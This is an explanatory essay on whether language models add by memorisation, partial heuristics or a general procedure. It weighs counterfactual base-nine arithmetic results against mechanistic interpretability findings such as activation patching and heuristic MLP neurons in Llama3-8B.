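# Arithmetic in language models: what altered test problems show and what the internal mechanisms show

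## The question and the two kinds of evidence

Large language models are neural networks that take in text and output a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. They learn to do this from very large collections of writing, and they learn arithmetic in the process. Nobody programs column addition into them, yet most current models complete "47 + 38 =" with 85. Researchers study how models produce such answers in two ways. Some change the problem and record how the answers change. Others trace the computation inside the network, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Arithmetic suits both approaches because every answer is clearly right or wrong and people know exactly what a general method for it looks like.

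### Three ways to get 85

A system could have memorized the answer. If its training text contained "47 + 38 = 85", it could return "85" when given "47 + 38 =". This requires one stored entry for every pair of numbers, which means 8,100 entries for two-digit numbers and 500,500 for all pairs of whole numbers whose sum is below 1,000. Neither figure is obviously too large for a network with billions of adjustable weights.

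A system could also combine partial rules. Suppose one rule responds to a number in the forties plus a number in the thirties, and favours answers from 70 to 88. Another responds to the last digits 7 and 8, and favours answers that end in 5. Together they leave 75 and 85, and it takes some further rule, perhaps one for pairs in which both last digits are large, to settle on 85. No single rule computes the sum. (The choice between 75 and 85 is the carry, which is where a collection of partial rules has most to get right.)

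Or the system could run a general procedure: 7 + 8 is 15, write 5, carry 1, then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8. It would still need to store the hundred sums of two single digits, but it can use the same table in every column and carry between columns, so the procedure works for numbers of any length.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) frames the open question roughly as whether models add digit by digit with carries or use a complicated form of pattern matching. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) still finds no consensus on how much models reason abstractly and how much they rely on memory and heuristics, but considers a mixture likely. It also points to strong evidence that carries remain difficult even for frontier models.

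Accuracy on ordinary sums does little to show how a model adds, because recall, partial rules and the general procedure can all produce the correct answer. Machine learning researchers usually address this problem by testing on examples that were not in the training data. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) points out that an example's absence is hard to guarantee when the data is text scraped from the web. Even a correct answer to a new sum is evidence only against recall, because a large enough set of partial rules would also produce it.

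Near-perfect scores make it even harder to infer how a model does arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 100% on simple additions for two Llama 3 models, 99% for OLMo 2 7B and 98.5% for Gemma 2 9B, although Gemma receives its numbers one digit at a time and the other three do not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can give the same output for every input and still compute it in radically different ways. A behavioural test also covers only a finite set of inputs, and many different functions agree on any finite set.

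### Changing the task, or opening the model

The first research strategy is to test models on inputs for which the candidate procedures give different answers. Wu and colleagues take a task that models do well and create a counterfactual variant by changing one default condition, one that most text assumes, while keeping the general procedure the same. For example, 47 + 38 is 85 in base ten but 86 in base nine, where 7 + 8 makes one nine with six left over. A system that runs the general procedure should do about as well on the variant as on the original, while one that relies on base-ten habits should do worse. A comprehension check, an easier question about the changed condition, helps rule out the possibility that the model just misread the instructions.

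Tests like this are behavioural, meaning they use only inputs and outputs, so they need few resources and work on commercial models whose weights are secret. They measure a difference in accuracy, but a drop alone does not show whether the base-ten habit consists of stored answers or partial rules.

The other strategy examines the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and its weights. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic work to deal with these internals and to intervene on them, so that its claims are about causes. Such work needs access that outsiders often lack and a lot of researcher time, and its explanations tend to be incomplete. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for behavioural tests, adds that internal findings are hard to turn into general statements about behaviour. It proposes using behavioural tests to find a pattern and mechanistic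 work to explain how the network implements it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Model families split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a single token for each number from 0 to 999. Qwen models and early Llama versions split 226 into the tokens 2, 2 and 6.

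How a model splits numbers into tokens affects how it handles carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) notes that Llama-3 has to produce all the digits of a three-digit answer in one step. A model with one-digit tokens writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to account for any carry before it has written the digits to the right.

Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that the result is a plain sum. After $L$ layers the vector at a position is

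$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (A_l + M_l)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $A_l$ is the output of layer $l$'s attention part and $M_l$ is the output of its feed-forward part, or MLP. Because the contributions add up, researchers can examine one of them separately, remove it or swap it for another.

Attention heads move information: a head reads from the residual stream at one position and writes to the residual stream at another. The MLP works on each position by itself. It consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is again a sum,

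$$M = \sum_n s_n v_n$$

where $s_n$ is how strongly neuron $n$ switches on for the current input and $v_n$ is a fixed vector that the neuron writes, scaled by $s_n$. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest score gives the most likely next token.

For a model with one-token numbers, "226 − 68 =" is four tokens, and the model predicts the answer at the equals sign, so the relevant information about 226, 68 and the minus sign has to reach that position. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for this flow of information in GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. They found that attention brings the numbers and the operator to the last position and that the MLPs there combine them. On the larger sums, the correct answer emerged only around layers 35 to 40.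 GPT-2 XL, an older model that is bad at sums, showed no such separation of roles between attention and MLPs.

### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe tests whether researchers can read a quantity from a model's activations. They run the model on many inputs, save the activations at some layer, and train a separate classifier to predict the quantity from them (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a study of single neurons in four open models, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained one linear probe per layer and position to pick the answer to prompts such as "226 − 68 =" from 1,000 candidates. In Llama3-8B, the probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

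A well-known weakness of probes is that a flexible enough one could do the subtraction itself if the activations at the last position contain 226 and 68 separately. Belinkov describes a check in which the same kind of probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success reflects its own capacity to memorise more than it reflects the model. Linear probes usually do better on this check than more complex ones.

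Ablation removes a component's contribution to measure what the model loses. Researchers set the component's activation either to zero or to its average over many prompts, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as slightly more principled. The choice affects what the experiment shows. If zeroing an MLP layer makes the model fail on "226 − 68 =", the layer may have carried the value 226, the operator, or the fact that the text is an arithmetic problem. Using the average over arithmetic prompts instead keeps most of what these problems have in common and removes what is specific to this one.

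Researchers also use ablation in reverse, leaving a candidate set of components intact and replacing all the others with their averages. If the model still shows most of the behaviour, the set is a circuit for that task.

Activation patching is more selective still. Nikankin and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but overwrite the output of one component, at one position, with the saved value.
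3. Record how the probabilities of the two answers, 158 and 38, have changed.
4. Repeat for every component and position, and average over many pairs of prompts.

With $r$ for the original answer (158), $r'$ for the answer to the other prompt (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ for the probabilities before and after the swap, the effect of a component is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

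In an invented example, a swap lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The ratio for 38 is 5, the ratio for 158 is 2, and their average minus 1 gives an effect $E$ of 2.5. Most of that effect comes from a rise of four percentage points in the probability of an unlikely answer, so $E$ can be large even if the model does not switch its answer to 38.

The pair of prompts determines what a positive result means. "21 + 17 =" differs from "226 − 68 =" in both numbers and in the operator, so the experiment finds components that carry any of the three but doesn't show which one a component carries. Baeumel and colleagues swapped attention outputs between prompts that differ only in the second number ("78 + 62" and "78 + 93") or only in the operator ("78 + 62" and "78 − 62"). Replacing the operator information at layer 14 lowered the probability of the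 correct sum by more than 30%.

The conclusion also depends on which run receives the swapped activation. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two experiments that are easy to confuse. The first puts an activation from another run into a run that works, which shows whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the answer. The second puts the right activation into a run that fails, to see whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If two neurons can each produce 158 without the other, disrupting either one changes nothing, so the first experiment misses both. The second experiment misses them if the model needs both at once, because restoring one alone doesn't bring back the answer.

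All of these results are evidence only about the kind of prompt the researchers tested. A circuit found on base-ten prompts may not explain how the model does arithmetic in other bases. Internal analysis is therefore limited in much the same way as ordinary accuracy, which is a weak guide to how a model will do on altered problems.

### Readable is not the same as used

Belinkov's main criticism of probes is that they leave out the model's own task. A probe can show, for example, that the activations at the last position encode whether 226 is even, but only an intervention can show whether any later layer uses that information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes three levels of evidence: what the model does, what its activations encode, and which of the encoded information it causally uses.

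Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found quantities in trained networks that a probe could read but whose removal barely changed the model's answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects, where activations in the middle layers influence the final count although a probe reads the count from them only poorly. So a component may still affect the answer even if a probe cannot read the quantity from it.

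### What would count as agreement

A drop in accuracy in base nine is compatible with a set of neurons that respond to base-ten patterns, but compatibility is not enough, since pure recall would produce the same drop. The two kinds of evidence agree when an account of the model's internal mechanisms predicts its behaviour. The account has to rest on interventions, not on probes alone. It has to imply which altered problems the model will get right and which wrong answers it will give to the others, and a behavioural test has to confirm those predictions. For example, an account made up of base-ten rules for ranges and last digits implies that the model will answer 85 to 47 + 38 in base nine. If the model gives the correct answer, 86, the account is wrong or incomplete. If it answers 84, neither the account nor a correctly executed general procedure explains the result.

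Agreement of this strength requires both studies to use the same model and the same kind of prompt, and the two best-known studies differ in both. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, and their headline results let the model write out its reasoning first. Nikankin and colleagues examined the internals of two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and had them answer immediately. Two such studies can agree at most on the kind of procedure the models use, whether recall, partial rules or a general method. This agreement in kind is weaker evidence. The studies can also disagree only because their prompts differ, since a model that writes its carries down can work through the column method over many tokens even if no single step inside it adds two long numbers that way.

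## What a drop on altered arithmetic is taken to show

The base-nine test comes from Wu and colleagues, who built counterfactual variants of eleven tasks, including chess, short programs and guitar chords. For arithmetic they chose two-digit addition, which models already did almost perfectly in base ten. Earlier studies gave some reason to doubt that this success came from a general procedure for addition. They had found that models calculate better with numbers that occur often in their training text, but a general procedure should work equally well on rare and common numbers.

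### How the test works

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function $f_w: X \to Y$, which turns an input $x$ into an output under a "world" $w$. The world is the set of conditions that people normally take for granted. For addition, $f$ is adding, $x$ is a pair of numerals such as 59 and 37, and $w$ includes the number base. In the default world of base ten the answer is 96. In base 11 it is 95, because 9 + 7 makes one eleven with five left over. The model's answer is

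$$h(f, w, x) = \arg\max_{y'} P_{\mathrm{LM}}\big(y' \mid \mathrm{prompt}_f(f, x), \mathrm{prompt}_w(w)\big)$$

or in words, the most probable output given one piece of prompt that poses the problem and another that sets the world. A counterfactual variant changes $w$, and the test compares the accuracy of $h$ before and after.

The prompt tells the model that it is a mathematician, names the base, lists its digits ("0123456789A" for base 11) and gives the addition problem. A second version adds "Let's think step by step", which usually makes a model write out its working. Neither version contains a worked example. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest PaLM-2, all from the first half of 2023. The comparison includes only closed models because open models followed the instructions so poorly in preliminary runs that their output often contained no recognizable answer.

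Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 sums at random for each of the bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Outside base ten, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-ten answer, so a model that always added in base ten would score zero on them. This excludes 12 + 34, for example, which equals 46 in all five bases.

The comprehension check has 200 questions per base, each requiring the model to name the number that follows a given one. Half of the given numbers end in the base's highest digit, so finding the next number requires a carry. In base 11, for example, 120 follows 11A. The other half end in 0 and require no carry. The prompt tells the model to reach the answer by counting through the few numbers before it.

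### Accuracy by base, length and number of examples

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | direct answer | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| | step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| | comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | direct answer | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
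| | step by step | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| | comprehension check | 96.5 | 77.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude | direct answer | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| | step by step | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| | comprehension check | 64.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 77.5 |
| PaLM-2 | direct answer | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |
| | step by step | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| | comprehension check | 51.5 | 53.5 | 100.0 | 72.0 | 93.5 |

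All four models are close to perfect in base ten when they answer directly, but in base nine GPT-4 gets fewer than a quarter of the sums right and the other three get fewer than 7%. Chance cannot explain gaps this large, because with 1,000 sums per base the sampling error is about three percentage points at most.

Writing out the steps raises GPT-4's accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowers it by 22 points in base 8. It lowers PaLM-2's accuracy even in base ten. Wu and colleagues suggest that an instruction to reason carefully may lead a model to treat an easy problem as a hard one, or that the model may have memorized answers it can't derive and so makes mistakes when it has to write out the steps. The second explanation would fit GPT-4's drop in base 8.

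Models mostly score higher in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten. The exception is Claude with step-by-step prompts, which scores 1.4% in base 8 and 4.0% in base 11, both near zero. So how common a base is matters more here than how close it is to ten, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as an effect similar to memorization.

For GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, they also varied the length of the numbers, with no worked examples in the prompt:

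| Base | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 24.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 32.2 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 87.1 | 83.4 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 24.2 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 33.2 | 9.1 |

For two-digit sums they then added between one and 16 worked examples:

| Base | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
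| 9 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 85.8 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 44.0 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 49.1 | 57.8 | 70.6 | 83.5 | 88.7 |

GPT-4's advantage in base 16 disappears as the numbers get longer, and at four digits it does worse in base 16 than in base 9. This is possibly because a byte is written as two hexadecimal digits, so two-digit hexadecimal numbers are very common in text about computing, while four-digit hexadecimal sums are much rarer. If so, the advantage comes more from familiarity with particular numbers than from familiarity with the base.

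When sums grow from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy in base ten falls by 15 points but remains above 80%, while its accuracy in the other bases ends at 24% or less. Wu and colleagues take this as further evidence of memorization, because extra digits should do little harm if the model has stored the answers and a lot of harm if it has to work them out. But a single procedure that is less reliable in base nine would also produce a slow decline in base ten and a steep one in base nine. If GPT-4 uses the same column method in every base and has, within each base, a fixed and independent chance of a slip in each column, its accuracy on four-digit sums is the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums. This rule predicts 96% in base ten and 14.9% in base nine, where the measured accuracy is 14.6%. Accuracy in bases 11 and 16 falls to about 9%, far below the predicted 32% and 55%, so something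 else goes wrong there. Stored answers to whole sums are also an unlikely source of the 83.4% in base ten, since there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so whatever GPT-4 has memorized is probably smaller than a whole sum.

Worked examples that go through a sum column by column, including the carry, make the largest difference. With 16 of them, GPT-4 reaches 87–89% in bases 9, 11 and 16, still 11 to 13 points below base 10. In base 8 the gap disappears, and a single example raises accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. In bases 11 and 16 a single example lowers accuracy, perhaps because only these two use letters as digits. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy levels off towards 16 examples and that more probably would not close the gap. This fits base 9, which gained under three points from 8 to 16 examples, but base 11 gained seven and was still improving at 16.

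### From a gap to a procedure

Written out in full, the argument that leads from these numbers to a claim about how models add has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Adding in base nine is about as hard as adding in base ten.
2. The model has understood that the numbers are in base nine.
3. A model with a general procedure for addition could use it equally well in both bases.
4. The model is much less accurate in base nine.
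5. So its success in base ten depends, at least in part, on something that works only there.

The original claim includes the qualifier "at least in part." GPT-4's accuracy is well above zero in every base tested, and on most of the eleven tasks, models that do better on the default version also do better on the variant. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that some ability transfers, and they describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum.

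A common reaction is that the result is trivial because models see mostly base ten in training and so do better at it. Wu and colleagues accept the comparison with the usual gap between training and test performance, but they argue that a learner with the right biases would have formed a concept of addition from the base-ten sums and could then apply it in other bases. If they are right, the gap is informative because it shows that these models did not fully do this. But their argument depends on all of the first three premises.

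#### Is base nine as hard as base ten?

Wu and colleagues concede that no objective measure of difficulty may exist. Base 11 has one more digit than base ten, and sums in base nine tend to be longer. The difference in length is tiny: of all sums of two two-digit numbers, 60% have three digits in base ten and 61% in base nine. The filter on the test problems matters more. In base nine it leaves only sums with at least one carry, and about 81% of these have three-digit answers. Roughly a quarter of random base-ten sums have no carry. The base-nine problems are therefore somewhat harder as a set, but this can explain only a little of the drop, because carries rarely caused errors in base ten, where models that answered directly got at least 98.7% of the sums right.

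The models' relative accuracy across bases is also hard to explain by difficulty. Base 16 has six more digits than base ten and 256 single-digit sums to know, against 121 in base 11, yet all four models did better in base 16 than in base 11 when they answered directly. The chess task also counts against this explanation. The model judges whether an opening is legal, and the variant swaps the starting squares of knights and bishops, so neither version looks harder than the other. GPT-4 named the new starting squares perfectly, but its accuracy on the openings fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing. Unequal difficulty may account for a few points of the gap in arithmetic, but it cannot account for a gap of 60 points.

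#### Did the models understand the instruction?

Two of the four models often did not follow the instruction to use a different base. A model that ignores the instruction and counts in base 10 still gets 50% on the comprehension questions in bases 8 and 9, because half of them have the same answer in base 10 (the number after 70 is 71, for example). Claude scored 47.5% in base 9, and PaLM-2 scored 51.5% in base 8 and 53.5% in base 9. Their low accuracy on sums in these bases may mean only that the instruction had no effect. Wu and colleagues reply that a model that counts perfectly in base 10 but fails in base 9 has still overfitted to base 10. That is true of the model as a whole, but it is not evidence about how the model adds.

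GPT-4 is a better case because it got 90% of the check questions right in base 9 but only 38.6% of the sums with step-by-step reasoning. Half the check questions need a carry, so even if all its errors were on those, it got 80% of them right. The clearest result may be GPT-3.5's in base 8, with 96.5% on the check and 8.3% on the sums.

A model that passes the check may still lose track of the base while it adds. The check prompt tells the model to count up to the answer, but the addition prompt doesn't. A model could understand the instruction, begin the sum and revert to base ten halfway through. For 59 + 37 in base 11, a model that has reverted to base ten answers 96, while one that makes a mistake while adding in base 11 will usually answer something else. The accuracy score counts both as wrong. Wu and colleagues released the models' full responses, so anyone can see how often models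 revert by counting the base-ten answers among the errors.

#### Would a general procedure transfer?

The weakest premise is that a model with a general rule for carrying would also do well in other bases. The carrying rule in the column method works in any base, but the table of single-digit sums changes. In base ten, 7 + 8 gives "5, carry 1", while in base nine it gives "6, carry 1". Someone who knows only the base-ten table can still work out 15 and subtract 9, but that adds a step to every column and another chance of error. So a model could use a completely general carrying rule for every base-ten sum and still do badly in base nine.

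A similar dispute arose over analogies between strings of letters. Hodel and West, and then Lewis and Mitchell, gave language models analogy problems with the alphabet in scrambled order and found that performance fell. For example, if the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n, and "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" should become "b f z n". Both groups concluded that the models' earlier success on analogies had relied on similarity to their training data. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the drop to difficulty with counting instead. To solve a scrambled problem, a model has to know where each letter stands in the new alphabet, which requires counting items in a list, and language models are notoriously bad at this.

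To test this, Webb and colleagues gave a version of GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. Without being told to, the model used code to look up the positions of the letters, and did the rest of the problem itself. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than about 200 human participants. With code, it did about as well as they did, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.496). Of the errors it still made with code, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% Lewis and Mitchell had found for people's errors.

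The comparison is flawed because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the use of code. Plain GPT-4 had to answer without any explanation, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning, which may account for some of the improvement. The version with code was also tested on only 120 problems, compared with 600 for the plain version, so a moderate difference from human performance could have gone unnoticed. Even so, a task can require several skills, changing one condition can strain any of them, and the drop in accuracy does not show which one failed.

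In base-nine addition, the obvious candidate for such a skill is the table of single-digit sums. The experiment with worked examples supports this reading for base 8. One example raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%, even though it contains only two single-digit sums, far too few to teach the table. GPT-4 must already have had both the table and the carrying rule, without fully using them under the plain prompt. The evidence is less clear in the other bases, because 16 examples contain 32 single-digit sums and may supply much of the table as well as the method.

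One can object that the analogy with Webb and colleagues is imperfect, because knowing what 7 + 8 makes is surely part of being able to add, whereas counting letters is not part of analogical reasoning. A defender of the original inference can therefore say that a base-ten table is the kind of component the test is meant to detect, one that works only for the default task. This seems right, but it means that "something that works only in base ten" may be a store of answers, a collection of partial rules, or the ordinary column method with a base-ten table inside it.

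A model may also convert both numbers to base ten, add them, and convert the result back. Wu and colleagues discuss this possibility for melodies, where a musician asked for a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. The variant is then harder because it contains the original task plus extra work. They reply that a model's reliance on such conversion may itself be a sign of overfitting to the default. For addition, this reliance shows that the model depends on base ten, but the model could still use any method to do the base-ten sum.

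The measured drop can also be too small. Nobody outside the companies that trained these models knows how much arithmetic in other bases the training data contained, and Wu and colleagues warn that the gap for truly unfamiliar conditions could be larger than the one they measured. GPT-4's 99.9% accuracy in base 8 when given examples could therefore equally come from a general procedure or from a separate set of habits for base 8.

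### New symbols for the same digits

Other researchers keep the base the same and change how the digits look. *Semantic Deception* (2025) gives the model a dictionary that assigns an invented symbol to each digit and operator, followed by a sum of three- to five-digit numbers written in those symbols. The model has to translate the sum into ordinary numerals and then add. Every dictionary is used with the same five sums, so the arithmetic cannot explain any difference in accuracy between dictionaries. The researchers hypothesized that symbols with more meaning of their own make the task harder. The failures behind the paper's subtitle, *When Reasoning Models Can't Compute an Addition*, may therefore arise in reading the symbols rather than in adding.

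*Addition in Four Movements* cites a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, as finding that models fail systematically when digits swap meanings or are replaced by new symbols. Swapped digits are probably harder for models than new symbols, because the usual meaning of 7 can still interfere when 7 is redefined to mean 3.

Results with new symbols are weaker evidence about addition than results from other bases. Wu and colleagues distinguish changes that affect how a task works from superficial ones, which a model can undo by mapping the input back to the default. Changing the base affects how addition works, since no relabelling of digits turns base-nine addition into base-ten addition. Introducing new symbols is a superficial change. A model that had only memorized base-ten answers could pass the test by translating the symbols, looking up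 the answer and translating it back, so success reveals little about its procedure. Failure is also ambiguous unless the researchers run an equivalent of the comprehension check, testing whether the model can translate the symbols when it has nothing to add.

### Newer models

The numbers for addition in other bases are from 2023. No published study appears to have repeated the full design, with filtered sums, five bases and the comprehension check, on the frontier models of 2026, but there are a few partial results.

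An appendix to *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports the most favourable results. It tested problems in non-decimal bases, using either the letters A to D or random tokens as symbols. GPT-3.5 failed in base five where GPT-4 succeeded, and the newer GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in every base with both kinds of symbols. This suggests that the drop on altered arithmetic shrank quickly after 2023. But the results consist of one pass or fail for each combination of model, base and symbol type, which is far less evidence than 1,000 sums per base, and the problems were built to accompany a study of linguistic number puzzles.

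*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes 6,000 items from the base-arithmetic task in a larger benchmark. It splits counterfactual reasoning into four stages: identifying the variables in a problem, drawing a graph of how they affect each other, saying which one has changed, and working out the new result. For the first stage it reports F1 scores, which reach 100 only when a model finds all the right variables and no wrong ones. GPT-5 scored 88.2 for the condition that changes, here the number base, and 82.1 for the intermediate quantities that lead to the answer. Gemini 2.5 scored 76.9 and 62.8. These scores probably reflect how well the models handle causal vocabulary more than whether they recognize the number base. GPT-4 could already count in base nine with 90% accuracy in 2023, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have trouble noticing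 which base a problem is in.

The largest recent data set comes from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had the different purpose of measuring how much a model gains from repeated attempts at the same problem. The paper tested eight open reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer: four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, two Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models. The problems were additions and multiplications in bases 7 and 10 with numbers of one to ten digits. There were 50 problems for each combination, and every model attempted each problem 32 times.

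In base ten, every model solved every addition problem at least once, up to ten digits. Multiplication in base seven was the hardest condition, with an average of 40% of problems still unsolved after 32 attempts. In 33 of the 80 combinations of model and length, more than half of the problems remained unsolved. One more digit could make a large difference. The 7B version of R1 left 6% of three-digit multiplications unsolved and 74% of four-digit ones. So reasoning models of this generation still have trouble with an unfamiliar base, at least in multiplication, though none of the eight tested is a current frontier model.

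On three-digit sums in base seven, the smallest model, the 1.5B version of R1, was right 8% of the time at the first attempt but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. Wu and colleagues point out that people might do badly in base nine under time pressure and still be able to do it with enough time to revise. The 98% doesn't show that the model has a similar ability and is merely careless, because if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of being right, 32 attempts would include a correct answer 93% of the time, however the model reached it. It would be more informative to know whether the correct sum is also the most frequent of the 32 answers. A sound procedure with occasional slips in different places should produce the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, while a model that keeps falling back on base ten should keep producing the same wrong answer.

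## Neurons that act as partial rules

The drop in base nine does not show how a model adds in base ten. Nikankin and colleagues studied the internal mechanisms of models with public weights, in a paper they first posted in October 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They concluded that these models do arithmetic by combining the effects of many heuristic neurons, a mechanism they call a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic neuron is an MLP neuron that responds to a simple numerical pattern and makes answers that fit the pattern more likely.

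The models had to answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out steps. Both numbers were at most 300, and every answer was a single token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
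| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

Division answers keep only the whole-number part, so half of the division prompts have the answer 0. This makes Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J look better at division than they are. Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B.

### From the circuit to 200 neurons per layer

The circuit found by activation patching consists of the MLP layers and a few attention heads. Multiplication needs 20 of Llama3-8B's 1,024 heads, and the other three operations need six each. Three heads serve all four operations. One in layer 2 copies the operator to the last position, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first.

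By then, the first MLP layer has already added some numerical information to each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. When Nikankin and colleagues blocked all information from earlier tokens from reaching the three heads' source positions, the circuit worked as well as before. So the last position receives separate descriptions of 226, 68 and the minus sign, and the model combines them there. This fits the probe results, since probes could decode the answer only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards.

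To measure how much of the model's behaviour the circuit accounts for, take the score (logit) of the correct answer $r$ as a fraction of the highest score of any token $t$:

$$NL = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(r)}{\max_t \mathrm{logit}(t)}$$

The faithfulness of a circuit $c$ is then

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model, $c$ is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced by its average activation, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced in this way. A circuit that does no better than averages gets 0, and one that supports the right answer as strongly as the whole model gets 1. The arithmetic circuit of Llama3-8B gets 0.96. This doesn't mean that it answers 96% of prompts correctly. If the right answer has a score of 19 and a wrong one has 20, $NL$ is 0.95 although the model gives the wrong answer.

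Nikankin and colleagues then ranked the MLP neurons in each layer from 16 onwards by their patching effect, kept the top ones and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.4% of the 14,336, were enough to keep faithfulness high. The total over 16 layers is about 3,200 neurons for each operation.

They located the circuit on prompts that Llama3-8B answers correctly. This is standard practice, but it means the circuit describes how the model succeeds, and the model could use different components when it fails.

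### One neuron as a key and a value

How strongly neuron $n$ switches on, $s_n$, depends on a fixed vector called its key, $k_n$:

$$s_n = \sigma(x \cdot k_n)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $\sigma$ is a function that keeps positive values and brings most negative ones close to zero. The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value vector $v_n$ determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Multiplying $v_n$ by the matrix that produces the model's final token scores shows which answers' scores the neuron raises.

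One neuron in Llama3-8B activates for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens for numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =" it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also the scores of 157 and 171. Other neurons have to narrow the choice. Suppose one raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Between 150 and 180, those are 153, 158, 163, 168, 173 and 178. A neuron for even results would then leave 158, 168 and 178 with the highest scores, and one for results with a 5 in the tens place would put 158 first. The order of the neurons doesn't matter because their contributions are added together.

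A neuron can respond to the size of a result even if no earlier component has computed that result. Llama 3 models multiply two terms to get a neuron's activation, $s_n = \sigma(x \cdot g_n)(x \cdot k_n)$, where $g_n$ is a second key. Suppose that $x$ contains a quantity $d$ that grows with the difference between the two numbers. If $x \cdot g_n$ equals $d - 150$ and $x \cdot k_n$ equals $180 - d$, the activation is positive only when $d$ is between 150 and 180. This example is hypothetical, but it uses only what the model has. It would not work for a neuron that responds to results ending in 8, because last digits do not rise steadily with size. That neuron would need some representation of the last digits, such as one that repeats every ten numbers.

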